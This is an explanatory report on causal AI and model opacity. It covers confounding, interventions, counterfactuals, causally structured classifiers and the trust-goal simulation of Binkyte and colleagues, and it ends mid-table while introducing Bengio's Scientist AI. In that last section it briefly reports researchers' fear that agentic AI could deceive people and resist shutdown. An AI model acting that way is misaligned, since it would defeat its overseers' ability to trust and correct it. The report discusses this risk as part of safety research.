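# Causal AI as a way to make AI systems less opaque

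## Opacity, correlation and what a causal model adds

Causal AI is a branch of artificial intelligence that uses explicit models of cause and effect. Most current AI systems are instead built around a neural network, a large mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit a large set of examples, so developers do not write the rules by which the network reads a scan or answers a question. The examples mostly record which words, pixels or measurements occur together.

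A network of this kind can be very accurate and still be opaque, meaning that people, including its developers, cannot tell why it produced an output or what it will do next. The common response is post-hoc explanation, in which a separate method explains the trained system's outputs without changing the system. Proponents of causal AI want to change the system itself, so that it decides using an explicit model of what causes what, which people could read, dispute and correct. Sceptics answer that such a model is hard to obtain and may be wrong, or that large networks already learn enough about causes without one.

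### Two meanings of opacity

Suppose a hospital trains a network to predict which patients will recover. The doctors may not know how the network's millions of multiplications turn a patient's record into a prediction. They may also not know what assumptions about the world the predictions rely on. If the network predicts worse outcomes for patients on a certain drug, the reason may be that the drug does harm, or only that doctors give it to the sickest patients.

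A person can understand the computation without knowing the assumptions. An engineer can trace every multiplication and still be unable to tell which of the two readings of the drug is right. Conversely, a team can delete a variable from the data, see the accuracy collapse, and conclude that the predictions depended on it, without understanding any of the arithmetic.

Philosophers of science disagree about how much it matters that people don't know how a model computes its output. Beisbart (2025), in *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, discusses the philosopher Emily Sullivan's claim that people can understand a phenomenon through a model that is neither simple nor transparent. That claim is about scientists studying a phenomenon, whereas a patient whom a system has passed over for treatment wants to know why it made that decision, which even a good theory of the disease may not explain.

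Sgaier, Huang and Charles (2020), in the *Stanford Social Innovation Review*, describe an American health care tool that failed because of a hidden assumption. US health systems apply risk-prediction software to roughly 200 million people to find those who would benefit from extra care. This tool predicted patients' needs from their recent costs. But spending on Black patients is typically lower than on white patients with similar conditions, partly because of barriers to access, so the tool failed to flag Black patients who had more chronic illnesses than white patients. Tracing the arithmetic would not have exposed the fault, because it lay in the assumption that cost tracks illness equally well for everyone. A causal diagram with an arrow from "access to care" to "cost" would have made that assumption visible, but only if someone had thought to include the arrow.

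### Two uses of the name "causal AI"

Much of what is called causal AI is used to estimate causes in the world. An analyst feeds in survey or hospital data and gets back an estimate of what a drug or a policy does. The *Stanford Social Innovation Review* article gives an example from Pakistan, where researchers looked for the causes of childhood diarrhoea in a survey of more than 15,000 households. A standard regression found twelve household variables associated with the disease, including the number of rooms, which is hard to interpret. A causal method applied to the same data produced a map with three direct influences: dry-pit latrines, certain water sources and the lack of formal rubbish collection. Health officials can inspect that map and dispute it. Those three may or may not be the real causes, but either way the study did not make an AI system less opaque, because no AI system in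 it was making decisions.

Here, "causal AI" has its other meaning, a system whose own decisions run through a causal model. Many AI systems have a world model, a part that represents how the world works and predicts the effects of actions. In a causal design, the world model has causal form, and the system uses it to choose actions. Designers can write causal structure into the system, which is called explicit causal integration, or train the system to behave as if it had such structure, which is called implicit causal integration. The implicit approach may improve the system's behaviour, but it doesn't produce a diagram that people can read.

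Using a causal model for estimation and designing an AI system around one rest on the same mathematics, so people can easily mistake success in the first for evidence that the second works. A readable causal map of diarrhoea in Pakistan is some evidence that people can read such maps, but not that an AI system can run on one or that its behaviour would then be easier to predict.

### A worked example

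A causal graph is a diagram of variables in which an arrow from A to B means that A directly influences B. In an invented example with three variables, a hospital has 1,000 patients with the same disease, half of them severely ill and half mildly ill. Its doctors give a treatment mainly to the severely ill patients.

| | Treated | Of these, recovered | Untreated | Of these, recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
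| Severe | 400 | 200 (50%) | 100 | 30 (30%) |
| Mild | 100 | 90 (90%) | 400 | 320 (80%) |
| All patients | 500 | 290 (58%) | 500 | 350 (70%) |

Severe patients do better with treatment than without, and so do mild ones. The bottom row alone makes the treatment look harmful, since 58% of patients recover with it and 70% without. This is because 80% of the treated patients were severe cases, compared with 20% of the untreated.

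Severity is a confounder here, meaning a common cause of two variables that makes them correlate even if neither affects the other. The graph has arrows from severity (Z) to treatment (X), because doctors consider severity when deciding on treatment, from severity to recovery (Y), and from treatment to recovery. The hospital wants to know how much treatment affects recovery, which is the effect the last arrow represents.

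For this it needs the idea of an intervention, which means setting a variable to a value from outside. The notation is do(X = x), and in the graph the operation cuts every arrow that points into X. If the hospital treats everyone, severity no longer determines who gets the treatment. In the data as they stand, the probability of any combination of the three variables is a product of three factors:

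P(z, x, y) = P(z) · P(x | z) · P(y | x, z)

The middle factor describes the doctors' habit of treating severe cases. An intervention removes it and leaves the other two alone. Adding up over the values of Z then gives the adjustment formula:

P(Y | do(X = x)) = Σ<sub>z</sub> P(Y | X = x, Z = z) · P(Z = z)

The adjusted recovery rate is the average of the rates within each severity group, weighted by each group's share of all patients. With treatment, it is 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 90% = 70%. Without treatment, it is 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 80% = 55%. The adjusted rate is therefore 15 points higher with treatment, whereas the raw rate was 12 points lower.

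The raw figures come from nearly the same sum, but they weight each group by its share among the treated, or among the untreated, instead of its share among everyone. For treated patients, this gives 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 90% = 58%. That is the right forecast for a patient if we know only that the hospital, under its current practice, chose to treat her, but it is wrong when used to decide whom to treat.

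### What the graph assumes

The 15 points came from the counts together with the graph, and the graph came from outside the data. In their definition of the field in *Causal Inference*, Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) write that studying the effects of interventions requires assumptions beyond those needed to study associations.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions in the graph. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, who developed much of this mathematics, uses the same three-variable graph in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018). He points out that the graph has no testable implications. Every pair of variables has an arrow between them, so the graph rules out no pattern of data. The most important assumption is that Z is the only variable that affects both X and Y, and data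 from any number of patients could not confirm or refute it. If the doctors also considered frailty when choosing a treatment, and nobody recorded it, the formula would give a very precise but wrong answer. The direction of the arrows also matters. If the treatment had come first and changed the severity, the raw comparison would have been the right one.

An effect is identifiable if, under the stated assumptions, enough data of the available kind would determine it. The treatment's effect is identifiable under the graph above because the hospital recorded severity. Some algorithms take a graph and a question and either return a formula or report that none exists. Pearl counts this report of failure among the strengths of the approach, because the analyst learns from it that the current data and assumptions are not enough to answer the question.

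The causal graph may come from experts or from causal discovery, which infers a graph over given variables from data. When the variables are not given, as with photographs or text, researchers try to have a system learn them from the raw data, which is called causal representation learning.

### From the graph to single cases

A graph shows which variables influence which, but it does not say how. A structural causal model adds, for each variable, a function that computes it from its direct causes and a noise term, which stands for everything else that affects the variable. For the hospital there are three functions:

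Z = f<sub>Z</sub>(U<sub>Z</sub>)

X = f<sub>X</sub>(Z, U<sub>X</sub>)

Y = f<sub>Y</sub>(X, Z, U<sub>Y</sub>)

Each function is a mechanism. In this example the noise terms are independent of one another, meaning there is no hidden common cause. Separating the mechanisms also matters for distribution shift, which is a difference between the conditions in which developers trained a system and those in which people use it. If the doctors change their habits, f<sub>X</sub> changes, but the other two functions can stay the same.

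Once we know the functions, we can ask about a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened in a particular case if one thing had been different. For example, we can ask whether a severely ill patient who went untreated and did not recover would have recovered with treatment. To find out, we use what happened to infer what her noise term could have been, set the treatment to "yes", and compute her recovery again with the same noise.

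Suppose U<sub>Y</sub> is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and a severe patient recovers without treatment if U<sub>Y</sub> is below 0.3 and with treatment if it is below 0.5. This patient was untreated and did not recover, so her U<sub>Y</sub> was at least 0.3. She would have recovered with treatment if it was also below 0.5, and the chance of that is 0.2 / 0.7, or about 29%.

A different function fits the table equally well. Among the 100 untreated severe patients, 70 did not recover. Perhaps treatment would have saved 50 of those 70 and prevented the recovery of all 30 who got better without it. Half of the 100 would still recover under treatment, but the chance that it would have saved this patient is 50 / 70, or about 71%. No randomised trial could distinguish the two functions, because researchers never observe the same person both with and without the treatment. The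 graph and the data are consistent with any answer between 29% and 71%.

The width of that range matters in court. As Pearl describes the civil standard, a defendant is responsible for an injury if, more likely than not, it would not have occurred without the defendant's action. A court could not use this range to decide whether the lack of treatment prevented the patient's recovery, because 50% falls in the middle of it.

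### Three levels of questions

Pearl arranges such questions in three levels. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) named these levels the Pearl Causal Hierarchy.

| Level | Form | Question in the hospital | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | P(y \| x) | How likely is recovery for a patient whom the doctors chose to treat? | 58% |
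| Intervention | P(y \| do(x)) | What share would recover if the hospital treated everyone? | 70%, given the graph |
| Counterfactual | P(y<sub>x</sub> \| x′, y′) | Would this severe, untreated patient have recovered with treatment? | 29% to 71%, given the graph; one number only with the functions |

In the last form, y<sub>x</sub> is the outcome under a treatment x that the patient did not get, while x′ and y′ are the treatment and outcome she actually had. Answering a question at any level requires information from that level or a higher one. A shop cannot learn from its sales records alone what will happen if it doubles a price, because customers may respond to the new price in ways they had no reason to before. In the hospital example, the graph supplied the missing information about interventions.

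### Where the proposal came from

In the 1980s Pearl developed Bayesian networks, which made it practical for machines to reason with probabilities. He won the 2011 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, largely for this work. By then he had long since turned to cause and effect, because he held that associations alone cannot answer questions about interventions. In a Quanta Magazine interview, *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect* (2018), he described the achievements of deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, as "just curve fitting", though he said he was impressed that curve fitting could solve so many problems. His point was about the kind of question it can answer. The 2018 paper argues that a system, however sophisticated, stays at the level of association as long as it optimises some property of the observed data.

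That argument applies only when the data come from passive observation. Pearl grants that children learn the effects of interventions by playing with things, and that planning systems learn them by taking the actions open to them. In 2018 he wrote that no learning machine in operation could answer a question such as "What if we ban cigarettes?" about an intervention it had not met before. Chatbots trained on text now answer such questions fluently, and the dispute is now about where the answers come from. Pearl later told Communications of the ACM, for *Causal Inference Makes Sense of AI*, that language models train on texts written by people who already have causal models of the world, and extract information from those texts without any experience of the underlying data. He also described machine learning and causal inference as partners, with causal assumptions determining which quantity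 to estimate and machine learning estimating it.

Pearl was mainly concerned with what machines would be able to do, and opacity was a side issue. His 2018 paper lists transparency among the benefits of causal models, but in the sense that analysts can see the assumptions in a graph and judge whether they are plausible. In the interview, which is closer to the subject of this report, he argues that people cannot communicate meaningfully with a machine that lacks their intuitions about cause and effect. He also outlines explicit causal integration, in which he expects humans to program the first models of reality into machines, which would later propose and refine models of their own.

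The stronger claim, that causal AI is free of opacity, developed in writing for policymakers and businesses. Sgaier, Huang and Charles contrasted the black box of deep learning with a causal AI that "doesn't operate within a black box" and whose reasoning researchers can check. All their examples, from the Pakistani survey to a study of why mothers in Uttar Pradesh give birth at home, are estimates of causes in the world. They also acknowledge that where nobody knows the true causal relationships, it is unclear what to check the results against. Their employer, the Surgo Foundation, was building tools to spread the method.

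Companies that sell causal software have a more direct interest in the claim. In June 2023 a business article on the World Economic Forum's site, *What is 'Causal AI' and why will it become increasingly important?*, told enterprises that causal models are "inherently explainable" because of how people build them, and that large language models were far from meeting the coming regulations. It offered no test of whether anyone understands a causal model better. The argument may be correct, but it needs support from people with no financial interest in it.

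An academic version followed a year later in Cavique (2024), *Implications of causality in artificial intelligence*, which compares causal AI with three other responses to bias and black boxes, including explainable AI. Explainable AI includes post-hoc methods such as SHAP, which scores how much each input contributed to an output, and LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's behaviour around a single case. Cavique objects that these methods often fail to give non-technical users an explanation they can understand, and concludes that causal AI is so far the least criticised approach. The objection is serious, but the conclusion is weak because a method that few people have used will also have few critics. Cavique also mentions a conference organised by causaLens, a vendor, among the signs of causal AI's relevance.

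Bélisle-Pipon (2025), in *Commentary: Implications of causality in artificial intelligence*, replied in the same journal that causal models need scarce expertise and costly data, often need rebuilding for each new setting, and go wrong when a confounder is missing. His strongest point about opacity is that a system may look transparent and fair while it rests on flawed reasoning. For example, a reader of the hospital's graph would see three arrows but not frailty, which nobody recorded. Bélisle-Pipon still thinks the research is essential. Neither he nor Cavique reports an experiment.

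Another advocate, Wagner (2024), writes about tort law, the law of liability for harm. In *Causal AI*, he hopes for software that could detect early, from existing data, whether a product such as asbestos is causing harm. This is again a tool for estimating effects. Wagner writes that causal graphs rest on the best available science together with plausible beliefs, and that a model may omit a confounder. He expects progress mainly on whether a type of product tends to cause a type of harm, while courts ask whether a particular defendant's act caused a particular injury, which is a counterfactual about a single case. In his closing pages, however, he predicts that many of the errors and hallucinations of language models will disappear once machines understand causation. Nothing in his discussion of graphs and liability supports this prediction, because a program that correctly estimates the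 effects of asbestos need not affect how a language model composes its answers.

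## The case for building causal structure into the system

A causal model makes a system's decisions easier to follow only if those decisions depend on it. Several researchers therefore want learning systems to reason with their own causal models. They include Pearl, Bernhard Schölkopf of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, and Elias Bareinboim, who helped to formalise Pearl's hierarchy. In its strongest form, their view is that the world consists of mechanisms that mostly work separately, and that if the parts of an AI system correspond to those mechanisms, people can inspect, change and reuse the system part by part.

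### Why separate mechanisms matter

The usual guarantees for machine learning hold only while new cases come from the same conditions as the training examples. Acting on a prediction can change those conditions, as it would in the hospital example. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) describes a web shop whose software recommends a laptop to a woman searching for a laptop rucksack, although she probably wants the rucksack because she already owns a laptop.

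Schölkopf and colleagues argue that causal models can cope with such changes because of a principle they call independent causal mechanisms. According to this principle, changing one mechanism leaves the others as they were, and knowing one gives no information about the others. The economist Trygve Haavelmo had made the first of these assumptions decades earlier. Schölkopf and colleagues give the example of weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. The two countries have different spreads of altitude, but altitude affects temperature in nearly the same way in both because the physics is the same. A model that stores this effect as a separate part can reuse it when applied to the other country.

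The hospital example shows how far a single change can spread in a model with the wrong structure. Suppose the doctors stop favouring severe patients and treat half of each group. One model stores the data in causal order, from severity to treatment to recovery, and another stores the same data in reverse order.

| Part of the model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| **Causal order** | | |
| Severe, among all patients | 50% | 50% |
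| Treated, among severe patients | 80% | 50% |
| Recovered, among treated severe patients | 50% | 50% |
| **Reverse order** | | |
| Recovered, among all patients | 64% | 62.5% |
| Treated, among recovered patients | 45% | 56% |
| Severe, among treated patients who recovered | 69% | 36% |

Both models fit the original data perfectly. After the change, an engineer has to relearn one part of the causal model but every part of the reversed one. Schölkopf and colleagues expect this to be typical. Their "sparse mechanism shift" hypothesis is that small changes in the data usually come from changes in only a few mechanisms. This empirical claim has exceptions. For example, an epidemic could change who falls ill, whom the doctors treat and who recovers, all at the same time.

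Modularity also lets a system reuse its parts. For a new task, it would need to adapt only a few of them, and so should need fewer examples. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) also expresses the hope that searching for compact models that work across many tasks would itself favour models whose parts mirror the mechanisms in the world.

A further step in the argument is that causal structure makes a system less opaque. If one part of a system represents how severity affects recovery, a specialist can check that part against medical knowledge without studying the rest, and an engineer can look for the part that a change in practice has made obsolete. Schölkopf and colleagues mainly promise robustness and reuse. In their comparison of model types, structural causal models get a "yes" for predicting the effects of interventions and for answering counterfactual questions, but a question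 mark for physical insight.

*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (Fokoué, 2026) goes further and calls causal structure a necessity. Fokoué's theorem divides a predictor's inputs into causal features, whose relation to the outcome is the same in every environment, and spurious features, whose relation changes in at least one. According to the theorem, a predictor that uses only causal features keeps its error low in every environment, while one that uses spurious features will do badly in at least one. Much of this follows from the definitions, since Fokoué counts any feature with a stable relation as causal. He also assumes that the mechanism behind the outcome never changes. Even if the theorem is right, it gives engineers no reason to write a causal graph into a system, because the system could meet the requirement by acquiring causal structure implicitly.

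### From raw input to a decision

Suppose the hospital installs an explicitly causal system that recommends treatments, and a new patient arrives with a scan and some written notes. The system would reach its recommendation in four steps:

1. A neural network maps the scan and the notes to named variables. For this patient, it puts the probability of severe disease at 60%.
2. Each variable has its own mechanism, often a small neural network, which takes only the variable's direct causes and a noise term as inputs. The recovery mechanism uses severity and treatment, and never the scan itself.
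3. The system simulates each available action as an intervention. It sets treatment to "yes" and computes the chance of recovery, then does the same for "no".
4. It compares the predicted effects and chooses.

Using the rates from the worked example, overall recovery is 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 90% = 66% with treatment and 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 80% = 50% without it. If recovery is all that matters, the system recommends treatment. A fuller version would also have variables for side effects and cost, and a rule for weighing them. Schölkopf and colleagues describe this kind of thinking with a phrase from the zoologist Konrad Lorenz, "acting in an imagined space".

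A doctor can dispute one part of such a recommendation. If she examines the patient and judges the disease to be mild, she can correct that variable, and the forecast becomes 90% with treatment and 80% without. If a trial finds that the drug works less well than the hospital believed, an engineer can replace the recovery mechanism without changing the rest of the system. The network that reads the scans is still opaque, and the doctor cannot tell why it arrived at 60%. The mechanisms may also be opaque, but each has few inputs and an engineer can test it separately.

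The same design can describe a robot or a software agent that acts repeatedly. Yu and Inamura (2026), in *Self-Evolving Cognitive Framework via Causal World Modeling for Embodied Scientific Intelligence*, a conceptual paper, write it as two equations:

s<sub>t+1</sub> = f(s<sub>t</sub>, a<sub>t</sub>, u<sub>t</sub>)

o<sub>t</sub> = g(s<sub>t</sub>, v<sub>t</sub>)

Here s is the state of the environment, a is the agent's action, o is what its sensors record, and u and v are noise. A conventional world model learns P(s<sub>t+1</sub> | s<sub>t</sub>, a<sub>t</sub>), the probability of the next state given the present state and the recorded action. Yu and Inamura want the model to learn P(s<sub>t+1</sub> | s<sub>t</sub>, do(a<sub>t</sub>)) instead. The two are equal if the recorded actions depended only on the recorded state, but differ if an unrecorded confounder, such as frailty in the hospital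 example, also influenced those actions. An agent therefore needs the distinction if it learns from records of other people's decisions, but may not need it if it learns from its own random experiments.

### The three steps of a counterfactual query

A full structural causal model also lets the system answer questions about a single past case. The answer for the severely ill patient in the worked example came from three steps. *Latent Causal Modeling for 3D Brain MRI Counterfactuals* (2024) lists them as abduction (inferring the noise), action (changing the variable) and prediction (recomputing the outcome with the same noise).

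For that patient, abduction only narrowed the noise to a range, because recovery was a yes-or-no outcome. When the outcome is a measured quantity, abduction can give the noise an exact value. Suppose a model computes brain volume in millilitres as 1,300 − 3 × age + U, where U is the noise. A woman of 60 has a brain volume of 1,150. Without U the formula gives 1,120, so her U is 30. If we set her age to 80 and keep U at 30, her counterfactual volume is 1,090, which is still 30 millilitres above the model's average for her age.

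Pawlowski, Castro and Glocker (2020), in *Deep Structural Causal Models for Tractable Counterfactual Inference*, built a system that does this with neural networks in place of hand-written formulas, and tried it on brain scans. It uses normalising flows, which are neural networks that can run backwards as well as forwards. If the mechanism f<sub>k</sub> computes a variable v<sub>k</sub> from its direct causes pa<sub>k</sub> and noise u<sub>k</sub>, running it backwards recovers the noise:

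u<sub>k</sub> = f<sub>k</sub><sup>−1</sup>(v<sub>k</sub>; pa<sub>k</sub>)

For whole images, Pawlowski and colleagues added a network that estimates the noise. The system can then show how a particular patient's brain might have looked if, say, she had been older. A successor, *High Fidelity Image Counterfactuals with Probabilistic Causal Models* (2023), produced sharp brain scans of 192 × 192 pixels, with local changes that matched the causal graph.

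A sharp picture can still be wrong. According to the survey *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (2023), the 2020 method needs a fully specified causal model and no unobserved confounders. Different functions can also fit the same data but give different counterfactual answers, as in the hospital example. A deep structural causal model uses only one of these functions, so it gives one answer, and which function it uses may depend more on how engineers designed the network than on the data.

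### A causally structured classifier

A more recent design is closer to the system in the four steps. It builds on the concept bottleneck model, a network that first predicts concepts that people can name, such as "smoker" or "cough", and then computes its answer from those concepts. Standard versions treat every concept as a direct cause of the answer. In *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models*, De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues (2025) object that a lung cancer diagnosis based on "smoker" and "cough" could then suggest that less coughing would reduce the risk of cancer.

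Their model arranges the concepts in a causal graph, which they obtain from a discovery algorithm and a language model. An encoder network turns the raw input into noise terms, one for each concept. The model then works through the graph from causes to effects and computes each concept V<sub>i</sub> as a weighted sum of its direct causes:

V<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>j</sub> θ<sub>ij</sub> V<sub>j</sub>

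A person can read such an equation easily, but another network sets the weights θ separately for each input, based on the noise term. This lets the model match complicated relationships. A doctor could read the equation for one patient but would find different weights for the next, and no explanation of why they differ.

With this structure, the model was about as accurate as an opaque network trained for the same task, scoring between about two percentage points below and three points above it on nine datasets. On chest X-rays, it identified collapsed lungs with 80.5% accuracy, compared with 80.0% for the opaque network. It also made better use of human corrections than other concept bottleneck models. Correcting "smoker" in this model also changes every concept further along the arrows, while the same correction in a standard model leaves the other concepts unchanged.

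De Felice and colleagues also tested whether they could remove a bias. They used photographs of faces and invented a hiring manager who needs an actor with a pointed nose but prefers attractive applicants. In the graph, "attractive" affects "qualified", which affects "should be hired". When the researchers set the value of "qualified" themselves, the effect of "attractive" on the hiring decision fell to 0.0%. In one of the other concept models, it fell only from 30.9% to 14.8%.

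The zero follows from the design, because the graph has a single path between the two variables and the intervention blocks it. This supports the proponents' case, because an engineer could have known the result before running the test. But this guarantee covers only the named variable. The network that chooses the weights for "should be hired" still uses the photograph, so an applicant's looks could influence the decision without passing through "attractive", a problem researchers call leakage.

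In another of their experiments, odd digits were green in the training images, but even digits were green in the test images. Every model failed the test, including the causal one, because the encoders had learned to rely on colour. When the researchers supplied the correct digit by hand, the causal model's accuracy rose to about 90%, the largest improvement of any model. Adding causal structure after the encoder made the encoder's error easier to correct but did not prevent it.

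Chen and Zhao (2026), in *Causal Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, give a mathematical reason why the encoder is hard to include in a causal model. Calculating exactly what a corrected concept implies for a particular image requires knowing how the pixels relate causally to the concepts, and usually nobody does. Chen and Zhao therefore combine two approximations, a neural network's predictions from the image and a causal graph's predictions of the correction's effects. Their system did only slightly better than five others on most ordinary datasets, but much better when the test images differed from the training images and people could correct some of the concepts. They assume that someone supplies the graph, that there are no unobserved confounders, and that the concepts contain everything in the image that matters for the answer.

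### Trust goals as demands for invariance

Removing one influence while keeping another is also central to a broader argument in *Position*, a position paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning by Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026), including Schölkopf. They begin with the familiar problem that efforts to make AI systems fair, private, robust or explainable often interfere with one another or reduce accuracy. They think this happens because each goal requires invariance, meaning that something about the system should stay the same when something else changes.

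| Goal | What changes | What should stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | A protected attribute, such as age or sex | The system's decisions |
| Privacy | One person's record enters or leaves the training data | The system's outputs |
| Robustness | The hospital, the population or the way of measuring | The system's performance |
| Explainability | Irrelevant inputs | The prediction, which should respond predictably to relevant inputs |

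Fairness constraints can reduce accuracy, because a system gains accuracy on its training data by using every correlation that helps. If age predicts illness, a system that has to treat all age groups identically loses some of that information. Some of this loss may be unnecessary. Age may affect illness through the patient's physical condition, which doctors should consider, and through the type of insurance, which they should not. A purely statistical constraint weakens both influences, because it applies to the overall relationship between age and the decision.

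Binkyte and colleagues instead propose selective invariance. The causal graph separates the paths from age to the outcome, and engineers block those they consider unfair and leave the others open. The researchers grant that statistical methods may be enough for a single goal and a known kind of change. They consider causal knowledge necessary when several goals must be met at once, because someone then has to decide which correlations reflect stable mechanisms, and generally cannot do so from observational data alone.

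However, the graph does not settle which paths are unfair. People may agree that an influence is real and still disagree about whether a decision should reflect it. Binkyte and colleagues accept this and say that some conflicts will remain. The graph makes the disagreement more precise, because critics can argue about a named path instead of a fairness score for the whole system. *Causality Is Key to Understand and Balance Multiple Goals in Trustworthy ML* (Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the argument, gives the example of COMPAS, an American dataset on reoffending in which Black defendants were more likely to be classified as high-risk. It suggests that a causal model might show that heavier policing of Black neighbourhoods distorts the predictions.

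### The readmission simulation

To illustrate the 2026 argument, Binkyte and colleagues simulated hospitals that want to predict which patients will return within 30 days. They wrote the structural causal model themselves, so they knew every true effect. It has six variables: age group (A), a laboratory result (X<sub>1</sub>), insurance type (Z), the hospital (E), a measurement artefact such as a difference in imaging equipment (X<sub>2</sub>), and readmission (Y). The arrows form these paths:

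- A → X<sub>1</sub> → Y is the legitimate clinical effect of age.
- A → Z → Y is an unfair effect of age through insurance.
- A → Y is an unfair direct effect of age.
- E → Y represents real differences in hospital policy.
- E → X<sub>2</sub> leads no further, so the artefact has no effect on readmission.

In the simulation, a patient returns if the following score, plus a constant and some noise, is high enough:

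1.5 X<sub>1</sub> + 1.5 Z + 0.2 A + policy(E)

Being in the group coded A = 1 raises the laboratory result by 0.8, which raises the score by 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 along the legitimate path. The direct unfair effect is only 0.2, but a change of insurance type adds 1.5, so deleting age from the inputs would leave most of the unfairness in place. In the three hospitals, the policy term is 0.2, 0.8 and −0.3, and the artefact averages 0, 1.5 and 3, respectively.

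The researchers generated 6,000 patients, used 70% of them for training, and repeated the simulation with five random seeds. They compared five methods.

| Method | Inputs | What the method does |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | A, X<sub>1</sub>, X<sub>2</sub>, Z | Fits an ordinary statistical model |
| Privacy | A, X<sub>1</sub>, X<sub>2</sub>, Z | Adds random noise to every input |
| Fairness | X<sub>1</sub>, X<sub>2</sub>, Z | Penalises differences in average prediction between age groups |
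| Partly implicit causal | X<sub>1</sub>, X<sub>2</sub>, Z | Trains across several hospitals, and on altered records with the insurance type redrawn as if the patient were in the other age group |
| Explicit causal | X<sub>1</sub>, E | Keeps only the inputs that the graph marks as legitimate |

They scored each method on five measures. Accuracy was the chance that the model ranked a patient who returned above one who did not. Fairness was how little the prediction changed when only the insurance type changed. For robustness, they trained the models without data from the third hospital and measured the error in the predicted probabilities there. For privacy, they had an attacker try to infer a patient's insurance type from the prediction and the laboratory result. Explainability was the share of variation in the predictions that came from X<sub>1</sub> and E, the causally justified inputs.

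The methods that targeted a single goal did worse on others. The fairness penalty nearly eliminated the influence of insurance, but it also weakened the legitimate effect of the laboratory result and made the model rely more on the meaningless artefact. Adding noise to every input reduced accuracy, and the attacker could still infer insurance from the laboratory result, since both depend on age. The explicit causal model did best on fairness, privacy, explainability and, according to the appendix, accuracy. The partly implicit method did best on robustness in the unseen hospital.

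Three of the explicit model's four wins follow from its list of inputs. It does not use insurance, so changing the insurance type cannot affect its predictions. It uses only the inputs that the explainability measure counts as justified, so its score has to be perfect, as Binkyte and colleagues acknowledge. They add that a sound test of explainability would require studies with people. They were less cautious in their 2025 paper, where they wrote that explainability "comes pre-packaged with the causal framework". On privacy, the attacker already has the laboratory result, and the hospital's identity carries no information about insurance, so the predictions reveal nothing new.

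The explicit model's higher accuracy is more surprising, because the model leaves out insurance, which strongly affects readmission. But it was also the only method that had the hospital's identity as an input. Binkyte and colleagues reply that the graph is the reason an analyst would include the hospital. That defence is reasonable, but an analyst without a graph might include it too, and the simulation does not show how the other methods would have performed with that input.

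The result for the unseen hospital shows the limits of a graph without functions. The graph includes an arrow from hospital to readmission, but data from two hospitals is not enough to infer the policy of a third. The partly implicit method had an advantage because it was also trained on four simulated hospitals with different levels of the artefact, which taught it to rely less on the artefact.

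Binkyte and colleagues describe the simulation as a proof of concept. They chose a single synthetic model to illustrate their thesis, did not vary its coefficients or graph, and gave the explicit method the true graph. Fairness and privacy both depended on insurance, so a method that reduced its influence improved both. The simulation therefore shows how selective invariance works when the graph is right, but not how often engineers would have such a graph or how much a wrong arrow would worsen the results.

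### Choosing between explicit and implicit integration

Binkyte and colleagues recommend explicit causal integration where people have to decide which influences are acceptable and may later have to justify that decision, because an auditor can trace a violation to a particular variable or path. Explicit integration gets harder as the number of variables, dependencies and hidden confounders grows. Engineers can draw a causal graph for hospital readmission, but they could hardly draw one that covers everything people might discuss with a chatbot.

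For large language models, the researchers therefore expect developers to build in causal structure mostly implicitly, through training. For example, developers can replace "he" with "she" in requests for recommendation letters and train the model to write equivalent letters. They can also add training data from varied environments, so that unreliable correlations no longer help the model. Binkyte and colleagues recommend explicit constraints on the few causal paths that matter most and implicit training for the rest.

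Another combination is a language model that plans with the help of a causal world model. *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (2026) compares agents given the true causal graph, agents with a graph recovered from the results of interventions, and agents with a non-causal world model or none. The tasks include operating software through its programming interface. The study treats the true graph as a reference for correct structure, not as an upper limit on success, which makes sense because an agent can have the right graph and still plan badly.

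Implicit integration also assumes that the training environments differ in the right ways. If they all share a confounder, the system may learn a correlation that is stable but spurious. For example, if doctors in every hospital took frailty into account without recording it, training on more hospitals would not remove the error, and there would be no causal graph in which a doctor might notice that frailty was missing.

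## The case for causal theories held with probabilities

The 15-point benefit of treatment in the hospital example is correct only if the graph is correct. Some AI safety researchers therefore want a system to hold many causal theories at once, give each a probability, and account for where the theories differ when it answers.

The most developed design is Scientist AI, from a group led by Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer and 2018 Turing Award winner. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They are mainly worried about agents, meaning AI systems that plan and act in pursuit of goals. They fear that training systems to imitate people or earn rewards could produce agents that deceive people and resist being shut down. Scientist AI would explain the world and answer questions about it without having goals. The researchers also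 call it a core safety requirement that people understand why the system produces its answers.

### Averaging over theories

Scientist AI has two parts. A world model generates theories that explain the data. Each theory is made of statements, in ordinary or formal language, linked as causes and effects. An inference machine takes a question X and a possible answer Y, and returns the probability of Y given X. For example, X could be "this severely ill patient receives the treatment" and Y could be "she recovers".

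The weight of a theory T, given the data D, follows Bayes' rule:

P(T | D) ∝ P(D | T) · P(T)

P(D | T), the likelihood, is how probable the data would be if the theory were true. P(T), the prior, is the theory's probability before the system considers any data. The prior favours short theories, and its value falls exponentially with the number of bits L(T) needed to write the theory down:

P(T) ∝ 2<sup>−L(T)</sup>

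A theory that takes ten more bits than its rival therefore starts out 1,024 times less probable. It becomes as probable as the rival only if the data are 1,024 times more probable under it than under the rival.

To answer a question, the system averages the theories' predictions according to these weights. Bengio and colleagues describe the step in words, but the standard formula is:

P(Y | X, D) = Σ<sub>T</sub> P(Y | X, T) · P(T | D)

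In the hospital example, one theory is that severity influences who gets the treatment. Another is that the treatment comes first and changes the severity. The counts fit both equally well, so suppose each has a weight of 50%.

| | Severity first | Treatment first | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
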